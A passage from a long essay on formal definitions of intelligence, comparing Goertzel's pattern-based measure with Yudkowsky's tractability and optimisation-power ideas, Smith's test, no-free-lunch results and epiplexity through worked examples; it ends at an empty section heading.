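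He gave the example of programs that compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Two such programs may use different methods and have almost no instructions in common, but one can replace the other. Blanking out a single instruction in one of them leaves a copy that looks almost identical to the original but may be useless. A measure that compares the programs' text symbol by symbol gets both cases wrong. An assessor has to know what the programs are for to judge them correctly.

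Goertzel's definition only needs some distance, and a crude one, such as the number of differing symbols, gives poor patterns without making the definition circular. It would be circular if it needed an assessor that could always tell which approximations are useful, because that would take a full AI. Yudkowsky's example shows that a good distance may be very hard to write down, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants sensible scores.

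### Measuring patterns by saved computation

Yudkowsky's main proposal was to replace simplicity with *tractability*. Under his definition, Y is a pattern in X if Y is a useful approximation of X and takes less computation. He didn't define "useful" in general. He assumed that X and Y were inside an AI trying to predict or change something, so that failures at its task would weed out useless approximations.

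In one of his examples, a small program checks whether a rare set of conditions holds and, if so, alerts the AI to a relevant concept. Suppose each check takes 1 unit of computing and the conditions hold once in every thousand checks. If the AI could find the concept another way using 500 units, the program is wasteful, because it uses 1,000 units to save 500. If the other way takes 5,000 units, the program is well worth running. Whether it contributes to intelligence therefore depends on what else the AI can do.

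Goertzel replied that his framework already covered this. *Re: definitions of pattern* (Yudkowsky, 2002), posted on 15 April, quotes him as saying that he allowed several definitions of simplicity, including "brevity of runtime". He regarded Yudkowsky's definition as a special case of his own, in which simplicity is some average of space and time requirements, and similarity is relative to what the system knows. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't seen this in what he was reading, and that Goertzel's definition was a special case of his.

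Goertzel was right about his own work. The condition for a pattern in *Structure of Intelligence* includes a term for running time, and *The Evolving Mind* (1993), another of his books, also takes into account the complexity of applying a process. This answers Yudkowsky's first message well, since that message concerned how much computation an approximation requires.

It is a less complete answer to Yudkowsky's second message, which was about the computing power needed to *find* a solution. He defined the distance between two points in a fitness landscape as the computing power that a particular system would need to get from one to the other. A program that prints the combination of a lock is short and runs instantly, so it takes very few resources by Goertzel's measure, but finding the combination might still take a million attempts.

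How hard a solution is to find also depends on whether a system can recognise partial success. Suppose the lock has two dials with a thousand settings each. If nothing happens until both are right, a thief may have to try 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 combinations. If the first dial clicks when it is right, she needs at most 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 attempts. Yudkowsky made the same point about multiplying and adding distances, and called a problem "manageable" if a system can reach the solution through steps that each look like an improvement.

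Yudkowsky argued that simplicity was a special case of tractability because an improbable step takes many attempts, so improbability can be converted into computing power. For example, someone who writes programs by tossing coins needs about a thousand attempts on average to produce a particular 10-bit program and about a million to produce a 20-bit one, so shorter programs are easier to find by blind search. A system with relevant knowledge may find a long program sooner than a short one, and he thought tractability was the more useful measure in those cases.

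### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. Deep Blue's method was far simpler than whatever went on in Kasparov's head, so Yudkowsky said it had the stronger chess patterns under the simplicity definition. But the two played about equally well, even though, by Yudkowsky's figures, Kasparov examined 1.8 moves a second and Deep Blue 2 billion. Under the tractability definition, Kasparov's patterns were enormously stronger because they saved him so much searching.

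The figure for Deep Blue is about ten times too high. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who worked on the machine, reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match, with a maximum of 330 million. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives 200 million in an article quoted in Tueschen's *Ray Kurzweil is incompetent for computer chess* (2003), and a contributor to *Partisan Review* (2000) gives 300 million.

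The figure of 1.8 positions a second for Kasparov can only be a rough estimate, but it is plausible. The *Partisan Review* contributor thought he could consider a few dozen or a few hundred situations before each move, and 1.8 a second for three minutes comes to 324. With the corrected figure of 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue still examined about 110 million times as many as Kasparov, so the correction hardly affects the argument.

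A bigger problem is that positions per second don't measure computation. Kasparov's brain did a great deal of work on each position, and none of it appears in the figure of 1.8. Yudkowsky himself doubted whether the measure applied to Kasparov. Comparing two machines is fairer. According to Kurzweil, the program Deep Fritz had about 1.3% of Deep Blue's computing power but played about as well, because it was better at recognising which lines of play to ignore. Tueschen's title suggests some caution about this explanation, but if Kurzweil was right, Deep Fritz had the stronger patterns in Yudkowsky's sense.

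Goertzel's framework can also favour Kasparov or Deep Fritz if running time has enough weight. The example therefore shows that program length alone is a bad measure of skill, but it doesn't refute his definition of a pattern.

### Does tractability need a surrounding AI?

Yudkowsky acknowledged that similarity, in his definition, depends on a role in achieving a goal, which is why "you need a surrounding AI for the definition to make sense". This looks like the original circularity, since it explains patterns in terms of an AI and then explains intelligence in terms of patterns.

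But the surrounding system doesn't have to be intelligent. How hard it is to get from one solution to another is just as well defined for a system that guesses at random as for an intelligent one. We could start with blind search, add a piece of knowledge, and count how many attempts it saves. Yudkowsky linked general intelligence to whatever makes a *wide range* of problems more tractable, and we could measure that against blind search too. Testing for usefulness doesn't require an intelligent judge either, because a judge can check whether something worked without understanding how.

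So using tractability avoids a circular definition, but makes it more obvious that the result depends on the system we add the knowledge to, the problems that system faces and its goals. For example, Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about whether online data had a tractable landscape, but under Yudkowsky's definition the question has no answer until we specify a learner. Language models have since learned a great deal from web text, so that text was tractable for at least one kind of learner.

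### Why no search method wins everywhere

Yudkowsky's phrase "a wide range of problems" can't mean all possible problems, counted equally. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Suppose a method tries options one at a time and never tries the same one twice. If we average over all possible functions from a finite set of options to a finite set of values, every such method does equally well. In symbols, for any two methods a and b,

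Σ_f P(v | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(v | f, m, b),

where v is the list of values that a method has seen after m attempts, and the sum is over all functions f.

A small example shows why. A town has three food stalls in a row, A, B and C, and each is either good (1) or bad (0). That makes eight possible towns. Two visitors each have time to try two stalls, and both start with A. If A is bad, the first visitor assumes its neighbour B is bad too and goes to C. The second visitor goes to B.

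| Quality of A, B, C | First visitor finds a good meal | Second visitor finds a good meal |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | No | No |
| 0, 0, 1 | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | No | Yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0, 1 | Yes | Yes |

Each visitor succeeds in six towns out of eight. The first visitor's assumption helps in the second row and hurts in the fifth. Across all eight towns, knowing that A is bad gives no information about B or C, because each is good as often as it is bad. The same is true with more stalls and more possible values. Whatever a searcher has seen, every value is equally common at each stall she hasn't tried.

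The theorem counts only the number of attempts and gives every function equal weight. It shows that anyone who measures intelligence by average success at search has to give some functions more weight than others. It doesn't show that all methods are equally good in practice, because real problems aren't a random sample of all possible functions, most of which have no more pattern than a series of coin tosses. Definition 4.5 uses the best single function rather than an average, but it still needs weights to calculate the proportion of environments.

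### Complex in the right sense

One way to select functions is to require complexity, as Goertzel does. But each half of the table has a pattern. In the first four towns, A and B are always alike, and the first visitor succeeds three times and the second twice. In the last four, A and B always differ, and the second visitor succeeds four times and the first three times. Both patterns are equally easy to state, so we can't determine which visitor is more intelligent just by requiring the towns to have a pattern. The towns have to be complex in the right sense, and a sceptic may suspect that the right sense is just whichever one favours the systems we already consider intelligent.

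In that case, the definition would amount to "intelligence is the ability to do well where intelligence helps". This is true but useless, because it doesn't explain what is special about intelligence. Strength is also the ability to do well where strength helps, and the same could be said of good eyesight or wealth.

Some of what Goertzel wrote supports the sceptic. Under his definition, a system doesn't count as more generally intelligent for coping with environments whose past patterns don't help predict future ones. In *Structure of Intelligence*, he remarks that a more accurate title would be *The Structure of Certain Liapunov, Structural and Reverse Structural Intelligent Systems*. Because he limited the definition largely to environments where finding patterns helps, he can't treat the importance of finding patterns purely as a discovery.

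Still, "where finding patterns helps" is different from "where intelligence helps", as long as we define patterns first. We can then ask separately whether the past structure of the environment, measured with a fixed set C, predicts its future structure, and whether systems that look for patterns do better there than systems that don't. The answers often agree, but they don't have to. If the market opens according to the digits of π, and C includes programs that compute them, its future is perfectly predictable from its past, but people who look for patterns in its record gain nothing if they never find the π pattern.

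Someone can also do well without finding any patterns. Suppose a woman eats at the market on Wednesdays and Saturdays just because she likes market food on those days. In the town whose market opens on those days, weather permitting, she averages about 5.6 points, as much as someone who worked out the timetable. If she moves to a town with markets on Mondays and Fridays and keeps her habits, her average falls to about 3.6, which is worse than eating at the café every day. Someone who looks for timetables could get back to 5.6 after a few weeks. The link between intelligence and finding patterns therefore shows up across many environments, but may not be visible in a single one.

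With C fixed, then, the definition is an informative equivalence rather than a vicious circle. It also leaves room for claims that could turn out to be false. Goertzel's main hypothesis in the book is that a system's general intelligence correlates strongly with the prominence within it of a structure he calls the master network, and nothing in Definition 4.5 guarantees that correlation.

The equivalence doesn't determine which C to choose, and we still have to choose one if we define intelligence by prediction instead of problem solving. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. But if we count every possible sequence of market openings equally, every forecaster is right half the time on average. To say that one forecaster is better than another, we have to say which sequences matter more. Likewise, the eight rows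 in the table of stalls don't determine which cases matter more. If neighbouring stalls in real towns usually share a supplier, the first visitor has the better method, and she can find that out by eating at enough stalls.

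## How much does the score depend on which patterns the assessor can find?

Changing C can reverse the order in which Goertzel's definition ranks two agents.

Suppose a strong pseudorandom generator, 2,000 bits long, stretches a 128-bit seed into a million-bit string. One assessor has the generator and the seed, so it can reproduce the string from 2,128 bits. If we ignore running time, it finds a pattern of intensity (1,000,000 − 2,128)/1,000,000, or about 0.998.

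Another assessor looks only for repeated stretches and finds almost nothing, because the string looks like coin tosses to anyone without the seed. In a million coin tosses, the longest repeated stretch is usually about 40 bits long. An instruction to copy it must include two 20-bit positions and a length, so it would be no shorter than the stretch itself.

The agents also face an easier task, predicting a market that has been held only on Wednesdays and Saturdays, weather permitting, for a million days. Only four different weeks are possible, since the traders either come or stay at home on each of the two days. The repeat-finder can store the four weeks once and replace each week in the record with a two-bit label. That takes about 286,000 bits, an intensity of 0.71. Suppose the other assessor uses the same description, so that the two assessors agree about the market.

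One agent knows the generator and the seed, so it predicts the string perfectly, but it tosses a coin to predict the market. The other knows the timetable, so it is right about the market on 94% of days, but it gets only half the string right. We measure skill on a scale from 0 for coin-tossing to 1 for perfection, which turns 94% into 0.89. Each assessor multiplies an agent's skill at each task by the intensity of the pattern the assessor found there, then adds up the results. This is much simpler than Definition 4.5, but it follows the idea in *Chaotic Logic* that success counts where there are patterns.

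| Agent | Score from the assessor with the seed | Score from the repeat-finder |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the seed | 0.998 × 1 + 0.71 × 0 = 0.998 | 0 × 1 + 0.71 × 0 = 0 |
| Knows the timetable | 0.998 × 0 + 0.71 × 0.89 = 0.63 | 0 × 0 + 0.71 × 0.89 = 0.63 |

The reversal depends on details such as the bad weather that sometimes keeps the traders at home. Without it, a program of under 200 bits would print the whole market record, with an intensity above 0.999, and the agent that knows the timetable would win narrowly under the first assessor too. Intensity measures how much shorter a description is than the record it reproduces, regardless of how hard the description is to find.

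The assessor with the seed sees a pattern that is really there, but it gives the agent top marks for knowing something the agent must have been told. There are 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would take about eleven trillion years to try them all. With a weak generator, the repeat-finder looks worse. An agent might work out the seed from the first few thousand bits, which would be impressive, and the repeat-finder would still give it no credit.

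Suppose an assessor has the generator but not the seed, and its C contains everything the generator can produce. The pattern then belongs to C, and the string counts as highly patterned, but the assessor can't confirm this without searching through the seeds. Goertzel's requirement that C be computable doesn't help, because it guarantees only that the calculation would finish eventually.

### Why nobody can certify that a string has no pattern

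An assessor with unlimited time could approximate K(x) from above. It would run every program a little at a time, steadily adding new ones. Whenever a program halted and printed x, the assessor would record its length if it was the shortest so far. The recorded length can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x). But in general nobody can tell when it has, because some shorter programs are still running and one of them might print x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs will halt.

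A time limit changes this. If we count only programs that finish within a billion steps, an assessor could in principle run every program up to a given length and check whether any of them prints x. This would take impractically long even for programs of 128 bits, but it would eventually finish. So an assessor can in principle establish that a string has no pattern within given limits on program length and running time, but not, in general, that it has none at all.

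Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem of 1974 implies that, for almost all strings, an assessor can't replace the search for patterns with a proof that there are none. For any formal system of axioms and rules that proves no falsehoods about K, there is a number L such that the system can't prove K(x) > L for any particular string x.

Suppose the axioms and rules of a formal system take 2,000 bits to write down. Consider a program that lists the system's proofs one by one, stops at the first proof that some particular string has a complexity above 3,000 bits, and prints that string. Say the instructions take 500 bits and the number 3,000 takes another 12, so the whole program is 2,512 bits long. If it ever stopped, this 2,512-bit program would print a string proved to need more than 3,000 bits, which is a contradiction. So the program never stops, and the system contains no such proof.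 Richer axioms raise the limit, but only by about as much as they lengthen the program.

On typical machines, according to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand. Yet if someone tosses a fair coin a million times, the chance that the result has a program shorter than 5,000 bits is less than one in 2⁹⁹⁵⁰⁰⁰. We can be as certain as we are of anything that the string has no such program, and still have no proof. We are confident because we know that a coin produced the string. An assessor that sees only the string doesn't know whether it came from a coin or from the generator.

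### Can a weak assessor rate a stronger agent?

In Turing's test for machine intelligence, judges exchange messages with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. The judges have to be intelligent, so the test can't explain what intelligence is without already relying on it. Warren D. Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)*, listed this among the test's faults and wanted a test that a machine could mark.

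The short version of his work, *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)* (2006), defines such a test with three participants:

- The *problem generator* is a program that uses random bits to produce a series of problems. With each problem Pₖ it also produces some secret data Dₖ.
- The *entity under test* sees Pₖ but not Dₖ, and gives an answer Aₖ. It can try as many answers as it likes, but only the last one counts.
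- The *solution checker* is a program that reads Pₖ, Dₖ and Aₖ and awards a score Sₖ, which is a whole number and at least 0.

The entity's result after time T is S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K, where K is the number of problems it has finished by then, so speed matters. Nobody tells the entity how the problem generator works. Each pairing of a generator and a checker is a different test. One entity is more intelligent than another if it does at least as well on every test under consideration, and better on some, in the long run.

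Smith requires both programs to run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of their input. The checker can then be much weaker than the entity it marks. Finding a factor of 9,797 takes trial and error, but anyone given the answer 97 can check it with one division. Smith's more ambitious example is finding a proof, under 200 pages long, of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. A simple program can check a fully formal proof line by line even if it couldn't find one. Smith thought the polynomial-time requirement was necessary because otherwise an examiner couldn't justify the marks to a sceptic.

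This partly answers Chen's worry that examiners will eventually need problems whose answers they don't know, because they need only recognise a correct answer. It also lets a very simple checker mark predictions of the pseudorandom string. The checker stores the rest of the string as secret data and counts the matches, so it doesn't need to detect any pattern.

But Smith's definition doesn't rank the two agents, because one does better on the string and the other on the market. To rank them, somebody has to decide how much each test counts. Goertzel would give more weight to tests with more pattern, but the checker can't measure how much pattern a test has.

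In one of Smith's examples, an entity has to guess the next N tosses of a coin in round N, and it gets one point if all of them are right. Its expected total over infinitely many rounds is only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If a strong pseudorandom generator replaces the coin, any agent that lacks the seed and has a realistic amount of computing power will get about the same score. An examiner therefore can't tell from the scores whether a test has no pattern or has one that nobody has found.

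An assessor can learn more from an agent's success than from its failure. If an agent correctly predicts the next thousand bits of a string that the repeat-finder considered patternless, the chance of doing so by luck is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The assessor should conclude that the string has a pattern, or that somebody leaked it. For stronger evidence, the agent could provide the generator and the seed, and the assessor could run them and compare the output. A weak assessor can therefore learn about patterns from the agents it tests, but it still can't give credit for patterns that no agent has found, and no agent can give it a similar proof that a string has no pattern.

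Smith hoped to get back to a single scale in another way. He proved that some program would, in the long run, score at least as well as any polynomial-time competitor on every test at once. It works through all possible programs, estimates how each would have scored so far, and uses the best. But the time it needs to catch up with a competitor grows exponentially with the length of the competitor's program. To match an agent that has the 128-bit seed built in, it would have to find the seed by chance. Smith argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can avoid this in the worst case, and he admits that the construction isn't very useful in practice. He later found that he had largely rediscovered earlier work by Marcus Hutter.

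### Structure for an observer with limited computing power

Smith's checker measures success but not pattern. Finzi and colleagues measure how much pattern an observer can find with a fixed amount of computing time, which they call *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity".

Part of their motivation is that measures without a time limit run into Chaitin's theorem. One such measure, *sophistication*, is the number of bits needed to describe the simplest set in which a string looks like a random member. A string with high sophistication must have high Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can prove that any particular string has much more than L bits of sophistication. L is a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models store terabytes.

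To define epiplexity, let X be a random source of n-bit strings. An observer models X with a program P that gives each string a probability and can also produce samples, all within a time limit T. The best such program is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of further bits needed to pick out the actual string once one has the program. If P* is the best program, then

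S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity, or the structure that this observer can extract. H_T is the *time-bounded entropy*, or everything that still looks random to it. Here are rough values for four sources of million-bit records, if T is generous but realistic:

| Source | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Market that is always open | Very low | About 0 |
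| Market on Wednesdays and Saturdays, weather permitting | A few hundred bits | About 206,000 bits |
| Fair coin | Very low | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Strong generator with a new secret seed each time | Very low | About 1,000,000 bits |

The last row rests on a theorem. For any observer limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε < H(X) ≤ n + c and S(X) ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant and ε is the observer's advantage in telling the generator's output from coin tosses, which is negligible for a strong generator with a long enough seed. Ordinary Shannon entropy, which ignores computing time, would be only 128 bits, the length of the seed.

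The observer's program can contain the generator, but this doesn't help without the seed. X has to be a source rather than a single string because, if everybody used the same seed for ever, the best program could include it and predict the whole string, using about 2,128 bits. If we weighted the two tasks by epiplexity with a new secret seed each time, the agent that knows the seed would get almost no credit for predicting the string. The repeat-finder also gave almost no credit, because it couldn't detect the pattern. Epiplexity justifies this result better, because no realistic observer could have learned the pattern from the data.

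Epiplexity also changes with what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a risk model that learns about crises from a market simulator's output. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the output given that code can collapse, because conditional epiplexity measures what the observer still has to learn. Goertzel's intensity measures how much a known description saves, so it rises when an assessor receives the generator and seed and finds a very strong pattern.

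Finzi and colleagues show that sophistication, one of the older measures of single strings, fails if one adds a time limit in the obvious way. One can treat a general-purpose interpreter with a timer as the "structure" of every string, and the program that actually produces the string as the "data", so that every string has the same small amount of structure. The same trick works on Goertzel's patterns, which consist of a program y and its data z. It doesn't matter for intensity, which adds the two lengths together, but it means that the length of y alone doesn't measure the amount of structure.

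### What the experiments measured

Nobody can search through all programs that run within a realistic time limit, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information the networks absorb. Their simpler estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, where the loss is the number of bits needed to encode each new piece of data using the network's predictions. Suppose a network predicting the market has a loss of 1 bit a day for a thousand days, then suddenly learns the timetable and the odds of bad weather. Its loss falls to about 0.2 bits a day, so the estimate is about 1,000 × 0.8 = 800 bits. With a fair coin, the loss never falls, so the estimate is 0.

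This method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity from another, and the difference needn't bound anything. A stricter method, which takes two to ten times as long, trains one network on samples from another and counts the bits needed to describe that training. The simpler method typically gives an estimate several times larger, but the two rank datasets similarly.

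In one experiment, the networks saw a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and had to predict the row after 48 steps of a fixed rule. The rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The results differed greatly between rules that are equally short:

| Rule | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low |
| 30 | About zero | Maximal |
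| 54 | High | Medium |

Rule 30 is completely deterministic, so an observer with enough computing power could predict every cell. To these networks it was noise.

Among the kinds of real data tested with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by records of chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact shade of each pixel. For larger amounts of data, Finzi and colleagues derive a formula from published trends in how loss falls with model size and data. Their figures imply that, in the limit of very large models, a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text contain about 90 billion bits of structure, or about 11 gigabytes, which is about 3% of the total information in the text. A trillion tokens of 8-by-8-pixel images contain about 1.3 billion bits of structure.

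These numbers matter only if structure in this sense is related to ability. The most direct evidence comes from chess. The researchers trained networks on the same games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. The second format is harder to predict, because the network has to work out how the game could have reached that position, and it had higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had learned from it were about as good at chess puzzles as the others, and clearly better at judging who was winning. That is encouraging, but it is an improvement on only one of two tests, using two versions of a single dataset. The researchers warn that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because the structure that a network learns may be irrelevant to it.

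### More computing power can reveal less structure

Another experiment with rule 54 shows why disagreements between assessors can't be settled by trusting the one with the most computing power. Networks had to predict the row after 64 steps. As their computing budget rose, the measured epiplexity rose too, probably because they learned to recognise more of the shapes that move along the row and what happens when these collide. Beyond a certain budget, a different kind of network did best. It wrote out intermediate rows before the answer, and probably just applied the rule repeatedly. That takes a much shorter program, so the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly.

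Chess is a larger example. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play, stores its skill in tens of millions of numbers. An observer with unlimited time wouldn't need them, because it could work through every possible continuation with a short program and the rules of the game, which take up a few hundred bytes. If that observer judged how much structure chess contains, openings, tactics and strategy would add nothing to the rules, and mastering them would add very little to an agent's score. Finzi and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon in natural data, where more computing normally reveals more structure. Still, a stronger assessor is not guaranteed to find everything a weaker one finds and more.

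So somebody has to choose T. As with gzip, the observer needn't be intelligent, and epiplexity at least makes the choice explicit. Other researchers have started to use the idea this way. *Video-Index* (2026), a benchmark for video understanding, defines classes of limited observers that try to answer its questions by shortcuts. The most limited class sees only the answer options, and higher classes receive more of the input. The benchmark reports how well each declared class does. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) describes Zhang and Levin's approximation to epiplexity, which one can optimise directly while training a network.

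The meaning of "epiplexity" is not yet settled, though. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the term for two different quantities, the length of a time-limited program and the information that an agent's internal state carries about its environment. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a fixed, in-principle quantity that doesn't depend on how learning happens. That is true of the definition, but estimates of epiplexity depend on how a particular kind of network learns.

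The definition and the estimate can give very different results, as the digits of π show. A short program computes the digits quickly, so the definition counts the first million binary digits as all structure and no randomness. A network trained to predict them would almost certainly never reduce its loss, so the estimate would be the same as for a fair coin. Finzi and colleagues think that using one type of network instead of all programs makes little difference to their comparisons, which is plausible for text and images. It matters more if we use the results to score agents, because tasks that this type of network can learn would count for more, giving agents of the same type an advantage.

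## Who decides which function a system is optimising?

Besides a set of patterns, an assessor using Goertzel's definition has to choose a function A for the system to maximise. In *Intelligence and Mind* (1993), the chapter of *Structure of Intelligence* that contains Definition 4.5, Goertzel accepted that this choice ends in a value judgement. The definition takes the best result over every possible A, which seems to avoid the judgement but lets a machine that nobody would call intelligent score very highly.

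A hash function turns an input into a string of, for example, 256 bits that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Some hash functions are deliberately slow, so that thieves can't quickly test guesses at stolen passwords. Suppose h is a hash function that takes a billion operations to compute, with no shortcut, and a circuit outputs h(x) whenever it receives x. Let A be 1 if the circuit's output equals h(x), and 0 otherwise.

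Definition 4.5 multiplies how well a system optimises A by how much computing it takes to optimise A. The circuit gets the highest possible first factor, because it needs only the current input, never has to predict anything, and so is right every time in every environment. The second factor is the amount of computing needed to calculate h, which we can raise by choosing a slower hash. In the earlier table of invented scores, perfect performance everywhere counted as 10 and a very hard puzzle had a difficulty of 8. On that scale the circuit could score 80, while the system that had mastered the timetable scored 12.

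Changing C doesn't help, because C affects only how unpredictable each environment is taken to be, and the circuit is perfect in all of them. The length of a time step matters more. A compares the system's state with the environment one step earlier, so the circuit has to finish within a step, but Goertzel doesn't say how long a step is.

The same trick works for any system that always gives the same response to the same input. We let A be 1 when the system does what it would have done anyway. Its score then depends on how much computation its behaviour takes, even if that behaviour is pointless.

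Goertzel could reply that *Chaotic Logic* requires the function's graph to contain patterns, and a hash function's graph looks random. That requirement excludes this circuit, but not one that copies the first half of its input and then appends a hash of the whole input. The second circuit's outputs have an obvious regularity and are unpredictable in detail, as *Chaotic Logic* requires.

### Goals as a way of describing a system

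Another reply is that the circuit has no goal. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asked in 2016 how we can tell whether something has a goal, and whether a thermostat has one. He took his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought having a goal depends on the relation between a system and an observer. A resident does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts.

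Sutton calls a system goal-seeking if it is more usefully understood through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. He defended the same view in a journal article, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020).

On this view, the woman looking for lunch has a goal relative to almost any observer. If someone closes the road to the market, we can predict that she will get there by another road, though we may not know which. But to predict the hash circuit's output from the "goal" of producing h(x), we have to compute h(x), which is as much work as following the circuit's mechanism.

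This would be circular if "useful" meant "useful to an intelligent observer", but we can measure usefulness without one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives a formula for how well a known utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, predicts a system's behaviour. In one example, a mouse gets +1 for reaching some cheese and −1 otherwise. The formula can give a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese as high a score as one that reliably finds it, because neither result looks like an accident. A high score therefore shows that the function helps explain the behaviour, but not whether the system does better or worse than chance.

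If goals depend on the observer and intelligence requires goals, then whether people are intelligent also depends on the observer, which is odd. Yudkowsky pointed out that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of people as having goals, because it could predict them as we predict the moving parts of a machine. People would not be intelligent to that mind, but they would be to an observer who couldn't predict their movements in detail.

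### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky made these remarks in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), where he proposed a way to measure how well a system achieves a given goal. We rank all possible outcomes and count those at least as good as the one the system achieved. The optimisation power is then

−log₂(number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of all outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the optimisation power is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

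Yudkowsky also applied the measure to plans, ranked by how well we expect them to turn out. Suppose the woman decides for each day of the week whether to eat at the market or the café, which gives 2⁷ = 128 plans. Eating at the café every day is worth 35 points a week. Going to the market instead adds 2.2 points on average on a market day (Wednesday or Saturday) and subtracts 5 on any other day. The best plan is therefore to go to the market on both market days and no others. No other plan is as good, so it gets 7 bits. The only other plans that beat always eating at the café are going to the market just on Wednesday or just on Saturday. The café plan is therefore among the best 4 of the 128, so it gets 5 bits.

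The calculation requires an order of preference and a measure of how much each outcome counts. For someone who wants to eat as little as possible, the woman's best plan is the worst of all and gets 0 bits. The measure matters too, since we needn't count all plans equally. We could compare her with a random visitor who goes to the market on one day in four:

| Plan | All 128 plans equally likely | Visitor goes to the market one day in four |
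|---|---|---|
| Café every day | 5 bits | 2.1 bits |
| Market on Wednesdays and Saturdays | 7 bits | 6.1 bits |

Knowing the timetable is worth 2 bits by the first measure and 4 by the second. Yudkowsky thought that people often use a baseline of this kind without noticing. A solution that is obvious to us seems unimpressive, even if a chimpanzee could hardly find it. He thought people said that AI had made no progress partly because they were comparing machines with what humans do easily.

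Optimisation power also doesn't account for how much effort the system used. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), therefore divides optimisation power by the resources used. In a footnote, it suggests making this definition more precise with standard distributions of preferences and environments, weighted towards those relevant to our concerns. For example, we care more about whether an AI can do science than whether it can paint abstract art. This is a reasonable way to choose tests, but the weights reflect the assessor's interests.

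The hash circuit scores very high on Yudkowsky's measure, getting 256 bits for each input, because only one of the 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs gives A = 1. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem when he asked how we know that no mind wanted the exact random-looking sequence we get from 30 coin flips. If one did, it exerted 30 bits of optimisation power.

His answer was that describing a system's preferences should shorten our description of what happens. Stating that a mind wanted this particular sequence takes about 30 bits and saves us the 30 bits of the sequence, so we gain nothing. The hash circuit passes this test, though. Suppose a program for h is 10,000 bits long. A thousand outputs take 256,000 bits to list, so the hypothesis that the circuit "wants" to output h(x) saves about 246,000 bits.

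Yudkowsky therefore added a further condition, that there is no better description of the system that leaves out optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, we needn't suppose that it wants to. Likewise, we can say that the circuit outputs h(x) without mentioning a goal.

### Recognising a machine without knowing its purpose

Judging a system by its goals seems to require knowing what they are. In November 2008, Yudkowsky tested this by imagining a machine on an alien planet. It is made of gleaming metal, its gears mesh perfectly, and its superconducting cables carry large currents. An explorer would conclude that something had designed it, even with no idea what it was for.

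Yudkowsky argued that the explorer recognises solutions to smaller problems that arise under many different goals. Metal keeps its shape, which is useful to anyone who wants to do the same thing for a long time. Gears carry force from one place to another, whatever the force is for, whereas most random shapes turning against each other would jam or fly apart.

This works only if the explorer assumes that the aliens are more likely to have some goals than others, for instance that they probably don't want something completely different every second. If every possible goal were equally likely, a heap of dust would be as good a candidate for a design as the machine. The explorer can make this assumption without guessing the actual goal.

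One commenter objected that we can't judge a design without guessing its purpose, because some machines, such as bombs, are supposed to fly apart. Gears that stay together are evidence of good design only if most designers want their machines to last. Others pointed out that evolution also produces intricate mechanisms, so correctly inferring that something was optimised wouldn't show that the optimiser was intelligent.

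*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* similarly proposes defining intelligence by how well a system achieves subgoals that are useful for many final goals. For example, a large supply of energy would help both a paperclip maker and a staple maker. This avoids calling a machine stupid for making few staples when it was trying to make paperclips. The hash circuit would rightly score badly, because it acquires nothing. But so would a system that cleverly pursued the goal of destroying itself as soon as possible, or a very impatient system that neglected to build up resources. The assessor no longer has to choose a final goal, but has to decide which subgoals count as widely useful, and that depends on which final goals are common.

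### Subtracting the length of the goal

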